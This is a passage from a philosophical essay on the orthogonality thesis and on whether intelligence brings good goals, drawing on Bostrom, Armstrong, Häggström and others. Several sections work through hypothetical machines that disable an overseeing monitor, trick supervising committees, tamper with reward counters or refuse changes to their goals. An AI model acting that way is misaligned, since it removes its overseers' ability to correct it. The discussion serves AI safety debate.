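When the planner chooses A, it knows that people will end up with no welfare at all. New information changes its choice only if the information is about paperclips. For example, if it learned that the factory in plan A was going to burn down after making 30 paperclips, it would switch to B, and people would happen to be better off.

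In this example, we can change the scoring rule and leave everything else alone. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on how AI systems work, points out that this is possible when a system's world model, planner and reward function are separate parts, but not in many other designs. Some systems save computing power by learning directly which actions score well under one particular reward. If the reward changes, what they have learned may be useless, and they may never have picked up facts that mattered only for other goals.

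*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar point about living things. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. A squirrel, for example, knows a lot about nuts because it eats them. Evolved intelligence is therefore "inherently value-laden", and scenarios that assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values are highly unrealistic.

Both arguments show that it can be hard to give a finished mind a new goal, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require this to be easy. Developers could train a second system from the beginning with a different reward, and *Orthogonality is expensive* itself distinguishes this freedom in design from the ability to switch goals while running. A machine that had learned everything in order to make paperclips would also have a value-laden intelligence, with paperclips as its value.

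### The exceptions

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which almost every point represents a possible agent. The words "more or less" in his statement of the thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind has no room to store a very complex goal, so a thermostat could not aim at a just society. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might be intelligent at first, but it would not stay that way for long.

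In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, goes through more of these cases and says the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also sets aside goals too complicated to use. An agent could not function if it needed five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or took twenty years each time it checked what the goal was.

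Arbital makes an exception for goals that dictate how a mind must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. An agent also can't do well at an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

These exceptions give no reason to hope that intelligence will rule out bad goals. Making paperclips is a simple, achievable goal that does not refer to intelligence. The same is true of many cruel goals. The limit on simple minds matters least for a superintelligence, which could hold almost any goal, however complex.

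### Three claims under one name

People use "orthogonality" for at least three claims, and the evidence for one may do nothing for the others:

- **Possibility:** a highly intelligent mind with almost any final goal could exist.
- **No extra difficulty:** building such a mind is no harder for one goal than for another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself.
- **Independence:** in practice, knowing how intelligent a mind is gives almost no information about its goals.

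Bostrom states the thesis as the possibility claim. Arbital calls the claim of no extra difficulty the strong form, and supports it with a thought experiment. Suppose powerful aliens offered us a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to grow food and do whatever science helped. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it could be at least as good at answering them without being twisted or confused.

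*The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on LessWrong, restates the strong form in terms of program length. The shortest program for an intelligent agent with a given goal should be about as long as the program for the intelligence plus the description of the goal, with some fixed overhead. If the intelligence takes a million lines of code, a 100-line paperclip goal would bring the total to 1,000,100 before overhead, while a good description of human values that took 50,000 lines would bring it to 1,050,000. So even if the strong form is true, human values could be harder to build in than paperclips, because they take longer to describe.

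The essay argues that the strong form is false. As a mind learns, its concepts change, and a goal stated in the old concepts may no longer fit the world. For example, if someone discovers that a house has more rooms than they believed, connected in different ways, any instruction that relied on the old floor plan needs translating, and there may be several reasonable translations. Some values also seem to depend on ability. Animals that can't do mathematics, for example, don't care about mathematical beauty.

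The thought experiment about aliens does not answer this objection, because it shows only that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for anything else, not that a goal will stay the same as the mind that has it grows. According to Arbital, the thesis would be in doubt if every goal except kindness were especially hard to hold on to. But a goal that shifts need not shift towards human values. Arbital reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals remain stable in powerful systems, and that human-friendly goals are not among them. In that case, the strong form of the thesis would be false, and people would be worse off than if it were true.

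The independence claim goes much further. Someone who dislikes music could become a concert pianist, but if we learn that a stranger is a concert pianist, we can be fairly sure that they like music. Intelligence and good goals might be related in the same way. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers wrongly infer independence from possibility, partly because "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. These samples are too small to establish much, but they suggest that the name causes confusion.

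The post also gives reasons why the two might go together in practice. Nearly all software engineers want to avoid wiping out the world, so they will try to build machines that get along with people. A system may also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

### Hume on belief and desire

The oldest argument for separating intelligence from goals comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act. Believing that it is raining won't make someone pick up an umbrella unless they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a mind could form every true belief, including beliefs about what is good, and still not act on them without a suitable desire.

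Hume also noticed that writers on morality often move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Arbital gives the example of someone who sees that the sun is shining and concludes that they ought to go outside. They must also be assuming something like "it is better to be warm than cold".

Arbital's argument does not need this observation to hold in every case. Facts about the world may sometimes establish what we ought to do. The thesis requires only that a mind can answer enough factual questions, such as "how many paperclips would this plan produce?", without answering any questions about value. A paperclip maximiser could choose its actions entirely by answering such questions. The worth of human lives would play no part in its calculations, so it would not hold the belief that they are worthless.

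Hume's account of motivation remains controversial. Immanuel Kant, as the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note, held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Bostrom therefore offers three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

1. Moral beliefs may motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire could outweigh them. A gambler may feel the pull of knowing that he should keep the rent money, and bet it anyway.
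2. Moral beliefs may motivate everyone who has them, but a mind could be extremely intelligent without having any. It might predict exactly which acts people will call cruel and never judge an act cruel itself.
3. A highly intelligent system might be so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs and desires are related would then not apply to it.

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* objects that these are only possible views, which someone might reasonably deny. That is correct. Bostrom has made the thesis much harder to refute, but he has not proved it. A critic who rejects Hume must also argue that every sufficiently intelligent system will form moral beliefs and that those beliefs will override all its other motives, which would take a theory of moral truth as well as a theory of motivation.

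### From ideal agents to superhuman machines

Armstrong tries to avoid these disputes by asking what kinds of machine could exist and what kinds people could build. His argument starts with ideal agents, then moves to machines with human ability, and finally to those with superhuman ability.

The ideal agent is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical construction that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. AIXI considers every computable environment and initially gives simpler ones a higher probability. It revises these probabilities as observations come in, works through every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. This procedure is the same for any reward, so AIXI would pursue paperclips or cured patients depending on which one it was rewarded for.

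AIXI depends on the incomputable quantity K, so no real computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent like AIXI designing a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. He says that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to believe that this designer would fail for some goals. They also have to believe that a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient machine with such a goal, or even pursue the goal effectively itself.

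AIXI shows that an agent's reward can vary freely, which is not quite the same as showing that its goals about the world can. Arbital points out that an agent of this type can care only about its own sense data, such as a reward signal. It could gain as much by tampering with the paperclip counter as by making paperclips, and redesigning it to care about objects in the world would not be easy. The imagined designer adds little, because no designer, however intelligent, can build a kind of machine that can't exist. The example of a human society is more persuasive. Well-paid people already put great skill into projects they don't care about, and it is hard to name a simple, achievable goal that a sufficiently motivated country couldn't pursue.

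In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build machines with human-level intelligence, they can give those machines almost any goal. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a machine could presumably have any goal that a person has had. For goals beyond that range, Armstrong gives the example of a person with a gun to their head, who will put all their intelligence into almost any task. A programmer could build a similar threat into one system by pairing a capable AI whose overriding goal is survival with a simple monitor that erases it if paperclip production falls.

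This would direct real intelligence at making paperclips, but the threatened part would want to survive and have no interest in paperclips. It would stop making them as soon as it found a way to disable the monitor, and greater intelligence might help it find one sooner. Armstrong expects that an AI resembling a human would eventually adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. That is a guess about psychology, and the argument from the range of human goals does not depend on it.

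The third step concerns machines far more intelligent than people. Armstrong considers two opposing views. According to "convergence", every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals. According to "incompleteness", at least some large categories of goals would be out of reach. He argues against convergence that designers with a goal of their own would use every trick they knew to stop the machine's goals from drifting, and that convergence requires that they all fail. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

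Armstrong's best argument involves an oracle, an imagined superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary machine designed to maximise paperclips. The machine would query the oracle about the outcome of each plan and choose the plan that produced the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, with the predictions and the scoring rule from the earlier example in separate machines. Anyone who denies that this could work has to explain why only minds with certain goals could have superhuman powers of prediction.

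A critic could reply that an oracle would need goals of its own to decide what to investigate, and that these might influence its answers in ways the ordinary machine couldn't detect. Armstrong admits a similar weakness in another of his proposals, to have a committee of human-level machines supervise a superintelligence, because the superintelligence might be able to trick any committee. He also accepts that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against convergence, and don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* adds that even if convergence is false, the goals of superintelligent machines might still be strongly correlated, as human goals are.

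### Whether an intelligent mind would revise its goals

People sometimes think about their goals and change them, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon accept that the orthogonality thesis holds for intelligence in the thin sense, which they call instrumental intelligence. But they think a machine able to threaten humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide that a battle is not worth winning.

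Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In stories about dangerous AI, such a machine would be clever enough to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone. They ask why it should not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that the machine could certainly consider that idea without accepting it. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Müller and Cannon's general might reason similarly, since giving up a battle can be the best way to win the war.

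Häggström does describe one situation in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful machine offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other machine will destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find. Accepting leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

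This reply works well for a mind with one clear goal. Most people have many goals and don't know exactly what they are, so when they reflect they often use one to criticise another. Häggström suggests that human flexibility is a sign of confusion about our goals, and he leaves open whether we have final goals at all. A machine with a similar mixture of motives might revise them as we do, but the result would depend on the motives it started with. A machine that cared about both paperclips and people might come to care more about people, but one that had never cared about people would have no such concern for reflection to strengthen.

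*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws nearly the same line between thin intelligence and wisdom as Müller and Cannon. It argues that wisdom can't just be intelligence with more computing power and better data, because then the orthogonality thesis would be false. This argument assumes the thesis, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts it. Häggström also admits that his own reply does not rule out a true standard for judging goals that would motivate any mind that understood it.

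### What the thesis does not show

The thesis does not show that bad goals are likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible goals without a specific reason. The size of that space matters only if developers pick goals at random. A burglar who guesses the combination of a safe may have one chance in a million, but the owner opens it at the first attempt. Whether AI developers are more like the owner or the burglar depends on how well they understand their own methods.

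A superintelligence can still be predictable if the thesis is true. Bostrom suggests that if we know what its designers want and trust their skill, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they chose. If its designers copied it from a particular person's brain, it might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

The orthogonality thesis also does not show that good goals are impossible to build in. According to Arbital, its two main consequences are that a nice AI is possible and that, if people try to build one and fail, the machine will not decide to be nice on its own. The planner that scores plans by welfare is exactly as intelligent as the one that scores them by paperclips, and every argument that the paperclip planner is possible also applies to the welfare planner.

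An argument for expecting disaster therefore needs further premises. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls one of them "alignment difficulty", the claim that it is hard to give an AI agent the right values, or at least hard to be confident before using the agent that it has them. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear whether this is true. Someone can be certain of the orthogonality thesis and still be optimistic about superintelligence, as long as they have good reason to trust the methods developers will use.

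## Would a more intelligent mind see what is good?

When a paperclip maximiser reflects on its goal, it compares the alternatives by how many paperclips they would produce, so it normally keeps the goal it has. But many philosophers believe there is a correct standard for judging goals that applies to every mind, whatever it wants. A superintelligence might discover this standard and revise its goals to fit, much as it would correct a mistaken belief about chemistry. Intelligence would then lead to good goals, and the objection's first premise would be false.

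### The argument from moral truth

The argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motive to do it.
4. In a superintelligence, this motive would outweigh all the others.

It follows that a superintelligence would do what is right.

Premise 1 is moral realism. Realists think that "it is wrong to torture people for fun" would stay true even if everyone denied it, just as the Earth went round the Sun when everyone thought otherwise. Parfit is one of the best-known recent realists. Premise 3 is motivational internalism. Suppose someone says they ought to visit their sick mother but feels no inclination to go. An internalist doubts that they mean it, while an externalist thinks they may mean it and not care. Kant thought that greater rationality brings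 both moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, which supports premises 2, 3 and 4.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41% supported internalism and 45% externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

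The argument needs several claims to be true together, a combination Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". To see why it needs them all, suppose someone proposes the Ten Commandments as the true morality. If the commandments were only a custom, a machine that studied them would learn only about human customs. If they were true but no reasoning could reveal this, the machine would never find out. Häggström also imagines a Go-playing machine that correctly works out that killing everyone would break the commandments, but does it anyway because it cares about winning at Go. A machine with a weak moral motive might hesitate briefly and then do the same.

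### Whether a machine could discover moral truths

Moral truths, if they exist, cannot be observed the way stars can. A commenter on the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suicide chess has nearly the same rules as ordinary chess, but the players try to lose. Nobody could work out which of the two games to play by studying the laws of physics.

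A realist can answer that nobody discovers prime numbers by studying physics either. A machine that ran the world's factories would need advanced mathematics, and the same reasoning ability might be good enough for ethics. But mistakes in mathematics tend to show up as contradictions or collapsed bridges. A mistaken morality can be consistent, and a paperclip maximiser that was wrong about the worth of human lives could make just as many paperclips, so it would have little reason to look for the mistake. Still, a superintelligence outperforms people in practically every field, so if moral philosophers can make progress on these questions, it presumably could too.

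### Knowing what is right and not caring

The standard challenge to premise 3 is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but is unmoved by it. An amoralist might give friends excellent advice about their obligations, or even teach moral philosophy, without feeling any motive to do what is right. Psychopaths may be real examples. If amoralists are possible, a superintelligence could be one.

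Internalists accept that people like this exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. They say that an amoralist who calls an act wrong means something like "what other people call wrong". Dung argues that this reply saves internalism without helping the argument from moral truth, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't limit which minds can exist. Suppose we define a "true fan" as someone who never misses a match. All true fans then have perfect attendance, but the definition doesn't make anyone attend. Similarly, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist could insist that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

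The argument therefore depends on what "discover" means in premise 2. If it means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence could probably do that, but so can an amoralist, and premise 3 does not apply to amoralists. If it means making sincere moral judgements, in the sense that requires a motive, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 2 then assumes that a superintelligence will have moral motives, which the argument was supposed to prove.

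Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might not be psychologically normal. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one, as when a gambler bets the rent money despite thinking it wrong. Some AI models have already described an act as harmful and then done it, although they may not have been making moral judgements.

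Dung also discusses an argument from the philosopher Peter Railton that doesn't depend on internalism. Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, since psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If so, developers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that moral ability differs from moral motivation, and that a machine could be superb at ethics and want only paperclips. This shows that such a machine is possible, but Railton's suggestion is about what usually happens when minds learn, and settling it would require evidence about learning. Dung leaves open the related question of whether developers can train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems whatever reward they use.

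### Irrational goals and formidable minds

Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so chooses a more painful operation on a Tuesday over a less painful one on another day. The man makes no factual mistake. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will feel the pain. Parfit concluded that some desires are irrational in themselves. If that is right, wanting to turn everyone into paperclips could also be irrational, in which case a fully rational mind would not want to do it.

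Bostrom replies that a mind could be formidable without being fully rational in this sense. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still predict and plan well. Someone with no sense of smell misses real facts about a restaurant's food, but could still plan a successful robbery of the restaurant.

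Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that skill at planning is fully independent of having good goals. He borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense has the same indifference to future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen argues that she is bad at planning because her goals keep changing and her present and future selves thwart each other.

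Hortense's trouble comes from a preference that reverses every week. A paperclip maximiser has the same preference every day, so it has no reason to hire thugs. Street was defending the man's rationality, and she described a strange creature whose indifference would be coherent because it really doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. Bostrom also allows that a superintelligence could have gaps in its planning, so even an agent like Hortense might be formidable on the other six days of the week.

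### The Kantian alternative

Followers of Kant hold that being a rational agent already commits a mind to morality, so they can argue that a superintelligence would be moral without supposing that it would discover moral facts in the world. Petersen names Christine Korsgaard as perhaps the best defender of this tradition. In outline, the argument is that an agent that acts for reasons must treat its own power to choose as something that matters. Other agents have the same power, so it would be inconsistent to treat theirs as worthless.

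If this is right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, machines that made themselves more intelligent would also make themselves more moral. Both conditions are open to doubt. Kant's idea of rationality may already have morality built into it, in which case skill at planning could grow without that kind of rationality. Petersen reports a more direct problem raised by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. It seems possible to imagine a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as he can and pursues this aim with complete consistency. A Kantian has to find a contradiction in Caligula's aims, but Caligula could admit that his victims' choices matter to them just as his own matter to him, and still want them to suffer.

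### Petersen's argument for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen agrees that Gibbard's objection makes the Kantian view controversial, and offers another argument that relies mostly on things Bostrom already accepts. He starts by pointing out that even "maximise paperclips" is a vague goal. Staples might count, and so might clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. It is also unclear whether something is a paperclip if the machine has used up all the paper and people, so that nobody could ever clip paper with it. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine must work out for itself what its goal is.

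This leads to a puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. The machine needs a standard for choosing between versions of its goal, or its choice is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. But any such standard looks like its real final goal. Yet people do seem to learn what they really want. Scrooge, in Dickens's story, comes to value warmth and good cheer over money, and most readers think he made progress. Petersen suggests that the standard is coherence, meaning how well a mind's goals and beliefs fit together. Coherence guides reasoning, but it is too abstract to be a goal itself.

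Petersen then argues as follows:

1. A coherent machine has to plan in cooperation with its future selves.
2. Software can be copied and altered, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
3. The same link runs backwards, from the machine to the people who designed it. To work out its goal coherently, it has to consider what they wanted, and they presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use.
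4. The designers' goals connect with other people's in similar ways, so the machine ends up looking for a coherent policy that takes account of everyone's goals.
5. To reason like that is to reason ethically.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument seems to be the one from the machine's goal back to its designers' intentions. A machine could learn exactly what its designers wanted and still want something else. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desires because those desires led to children, and they use contraception anyway. Petersen would answer that a machine with an unfinished goal has to finish it somehow, and that the intentions behind it are the obvious place to look. But a machine might find it just as coherent to settle on whatever kind of paperclip is cheapest to make.

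Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because each step of his argument is plausible but all of them together are much less so. (Five independent steps that were each 80% likely would all be true only about 33% of the time.) He also grants that the argument doesn't cover simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that specification were enough to start a superintelligence, people would be "in serious trouble". In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), he still lists the puzzle about learning final values as a problem for AI safety.

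### If moral truth left people out

Discovering moral truth would lead a superintelligence to share human values only if those values are roughly correct, and it might discover that people have been badly wrong. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks an AI might share our values because it had discovered the same ones, and calls this possibility "natural alignment".

Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose it is true that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A machine that acted on this truth would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very good at that, so it would turn our atoms into something that is. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would get almost the whole accessible universe and people would keep the Milky Way. But a machine that cared only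 about the moral truth would have no reason to accept it, because it could fill our galaxy with pleasure too.

*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, describes how attempts to make a superintelligence safe could backfire. To look after people reliably, a machine would need to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and suffer setbacks, so it would have to be a rational agent. But if Kant was right, rational agents come to share the same values as they learn more, and those values might not include concern for humans. A narrower machine without that understanding would never discover them. The argument is speculative, since nobody has shown that rational agents converge on the same values.

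Someone who wants machines to succeed us would welcome a superintelligence that did what was truly right, even if it left no room for people. But that would realize the original worry, since the machine might share nothing that people care about. A successionist who relied on this argument would also be valuing moral truth above intelligence, and wanting intelligence as a way to reach it.

Häggström is sceptical of the tall order but thinks it would be imprudent to give it zero probability. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% if the tall order were false and zero if it were true. Someone who thought it 30% likely to be true would put the chance of catastrophe at 7%, which is lower but still high enough to worry about.

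### Whether the argument for AI risk uses two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon use the distinction between instrumental and general intelligence to attack the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. In their version of the argument, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but think "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second, which would make the argument invalid.

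Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks false to them, because people with general intelligence do reflect on their goals and revise them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs that play Go far better than any human threaten nobody, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its power supply or its opponent's psychology, and Müller and Cannon count that as general intelligence again.

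Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. It already includes thinking about the power supply, because that helps a machine win at Go. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from accepting that claim. It could also question its goal by considering the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility". If that means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when everything else is equal, and the machine will reject it *because* it is intelligent. If it means something independent of the machine's goal, such as more suffering, the machine may accept the claim and not care.

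This answers the charge of ambiguity, but Häggström later admitted that another of his arguments is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that protecting ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that machines can have fixed final goals, and the tall order, if true, would undermine that assumption.

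Müller and Cannon considered two assumptions that might repair the argument for AI risk. One is that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals is pointless. The other is that a machine could see what is right and not be motivated to do it. They object that people who warn about AI have not defended either assumption. That was a fair complaint about the literature in 2021, but the second assumption requires only that such a machine be possible. Even internalists, who hold that moral judgment necessarily motivates, can accept this if the machine is described differently.

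### Why an agent would refuse to change its goals

A machine that couldn't be argued out of its goal might still be tempted to change it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, asks whether a machine that wants only tiny titanium cubes would choose to become one that wants happiness. The machine can correctly predict that its future self would be happy, would be glad of the change, and would never want to go back. But it also predicts that this future self would spend some resources on happiness and so make fewer cubes.

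Suppose the machine expects to make 1,000 cubes if it stays as it is. If it changes, it expects to make 10 cubes and have 990 units of happiness. Its future self would count the happiness and prefer the second outcome. But the present machine makes the choice, and it counts only cubes, so it refuses to change.

The supplement then reverses the example by having an alien offer you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back, because that would mean fewer cubes. Hardly anyone would think this a good reason to take the pill. You would be giving up your friends and everything else you love, and your later enthusiasm for cubes would not make up for that. The cube maximiser has the same reason to turn down happiness.

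Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". He thinks it may matter even more than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if another pursues the same goal. But he also describes several situations in which an agent might change its own final goals.

An agent might change its final goals to win trust. If others can inspect its goals, it may miss out on useful deals because nobody believes it will keep its word. It could then make promise-keeping one of its final goals and let them check. Others may also reward or threaten it because of its goals. In Häggström's story, a powerful machine offers a mountain of paperclips to a rival if it gives up wanting them. Some agents also have goals about their own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate. And if part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never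 affect a decision, an agent might delete it to save space.

People change their final goals more easily than this list suggests. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't like children much but decides to have one, correctly expecting to end up loving the child for its own sake. They might already want to become a person who loves someone in that way. Bostrom adds that people's uncertainty about their own goals often lets those goals drift.

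The titanium-cube argument therefore covers only deliberate changes by agents that know what they want. It doesn't rule out accidental changes or changes that developers make during training. It also assumes that an agent chooses only by the goals it already has, which is Hume's view of motivation and which Kantians deny. So the argument is a good reason to expect a machine with a clear goal to defend that goal, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks that moral truth would move any mind that understood it.

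Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a middle position in which a machine that reflects on its goal might end up with one of a handful of goals, some good for people and some terrible. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could end up with almost any goal. If the tall order is true, it would always end up with the same one. In the middle case, developers would need to give the machine a starting goal close enough to a good one for reflection to lead there.

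### The thin and thick dilemma

Someone who ranks intelligence highest could avoid most of this dispute by using "intelligence" in its thick sense. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a 2025 essay, claims that telling better from worse is part of intelligence. It classes a system with enormous planning ability and an arbitrary goal as "superhuman narrow optimization" rather than "superintelligence". In its view, real superintelligence would be "superwisdom", which recognises what is objectively valuable and preserves it.

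The essay's evidence comes largely from geometry and biology. Bees build hexagonal cells, which enclose a given area with less wall than squares or triangles do. Spheres hold the most volume for their surface area. Dolphins and sharks separately evolved similar shapes because those shapes move well through water. According to the essay, any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise such patterns, and the same ability would let it recognise what is valuable in ethics. The essay's test for value is whether something creates or sustains complex systems whose parts achieve more together than they could alone. Turning the living world into computer hardware would fail this test, because it would replace great complexity with uniformity.

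Hexagonal cells need about 7% less wall than square cells of the same area, not 15% as the essay says, but this is useful only to someone who wants to save wall. A paperclip maximiser would recognise the pattern and use it to pack its warehouses. Recognising an efficient way to reach an end is thin intelligence, and the essay gives no good reason to think it brings knowledge of which ends are worth reaching. The complexity test has the same problem. A machine could measure complexity accurately without wanting more of it, and some complex systems, such as an efficient secret police, are not worth preserving.

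The essay also predicts that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because people have the rare capacity to create minds greater than their own. This is an odd reason to rely on, since once a superintelligence exists, it can create such minds better than people can.

These two senses of "intelligence" create a dilemma for anyone who ranks it highest. Developers may well build a superintelligence in the thin sense, but it need not be good. A superintelligence in the thick sense would be good by definition, but there is no guarantee that developers will build one. Someone who relies on the thin sense to predict that superintelligence is coming, and on the thick sense to welcome it, is using one word for two different things.

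One way out would be to show that enough thin intelligence produces thick intelligence. The argument from moral truth, the Kantian view and Petersen's argument are all attempts to do this, and a person who finds one of them convincing can accept the thin sense and still expect good machines. Choosing the thick definition doesn't justify the same expectation. Suppose a company announces a machine that beats every person at every test of prediction, planning and problem-solving, including a written exam in ethics. It is superintelligent in the thin sense, but we would still have to find out whether its goals are good, and we couldn't call it superintelligent in the thick sense until we had.

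## Do competition and self-improvement favour particular values?

Someone can accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible and still doubt that it would last. A bright orange hare is also possible, but hawks would soon spot and kill it. If machines with different goals had to compete for energy and materials, or rebuilt themselves many times, some goals might similarly die out. Some writers expect the surviving machines to pursue only more intelligence, while others expect them to have something like human curiosity and friendship.

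### The claim that only the pursuit of intelligence lasts

The philosopher Nick Land defended the boldest version of this idea in his blog post "Against Orthogonality". He and his opponents agree that, whatever its final goal, a machine will probably need to keep running, use its resources efficiently, acquire more of them and find new ways of doing things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called these the "basic AI drives", and most people treat them as instrumental goals. Land claimed instead that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted by the blogger Malcolm Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*).

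Land's reason was that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy [overgrowth] of an instrumental value". For example, our ancestors ate sweet fruit because it gave them energy, and people now want sweetness for its own sake, even in drinks with no calories. Land thought intelligence was the greatest of the drives because it helps with all the others. A machine devoted to becoming more intelligent would therefore outcompete one that held back for the sake of some other goal.

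But evolution also made people want sex, status and company for their own sake, and none of these desires has displaced the others. If final values start out as means to other ends, a machine might come to value any habit that was once useful to it, including one that nobody would have guessed. Pollack defends the human concerns that Land called "monkey business". He grants that all our values, including loyalty and love, may have evolved because they helped to spread genes, but he objects that Land cannot know that there are no purposes beyond nature. If there are none, Pollack adds, he is free to choose the health and happiness of human societies as his goal, and has no duty to serve intelligence.

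Land also argued from a variation on a well-known example, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want anyone killed. Land imagined a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thought that refusing this pill means trusting something above intelligence, and that nobody can defend doing so without relying on intelligence. But people can rely on an ability and still refuse to increase it if the side effects might be bad enough. A surgeon relies on her steady hands, but would still turn down a drug that made them steadier if it might also make her indifferent to her patients. Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or first work out which of his values he would be willing to lose.

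### The argument from selection pressure

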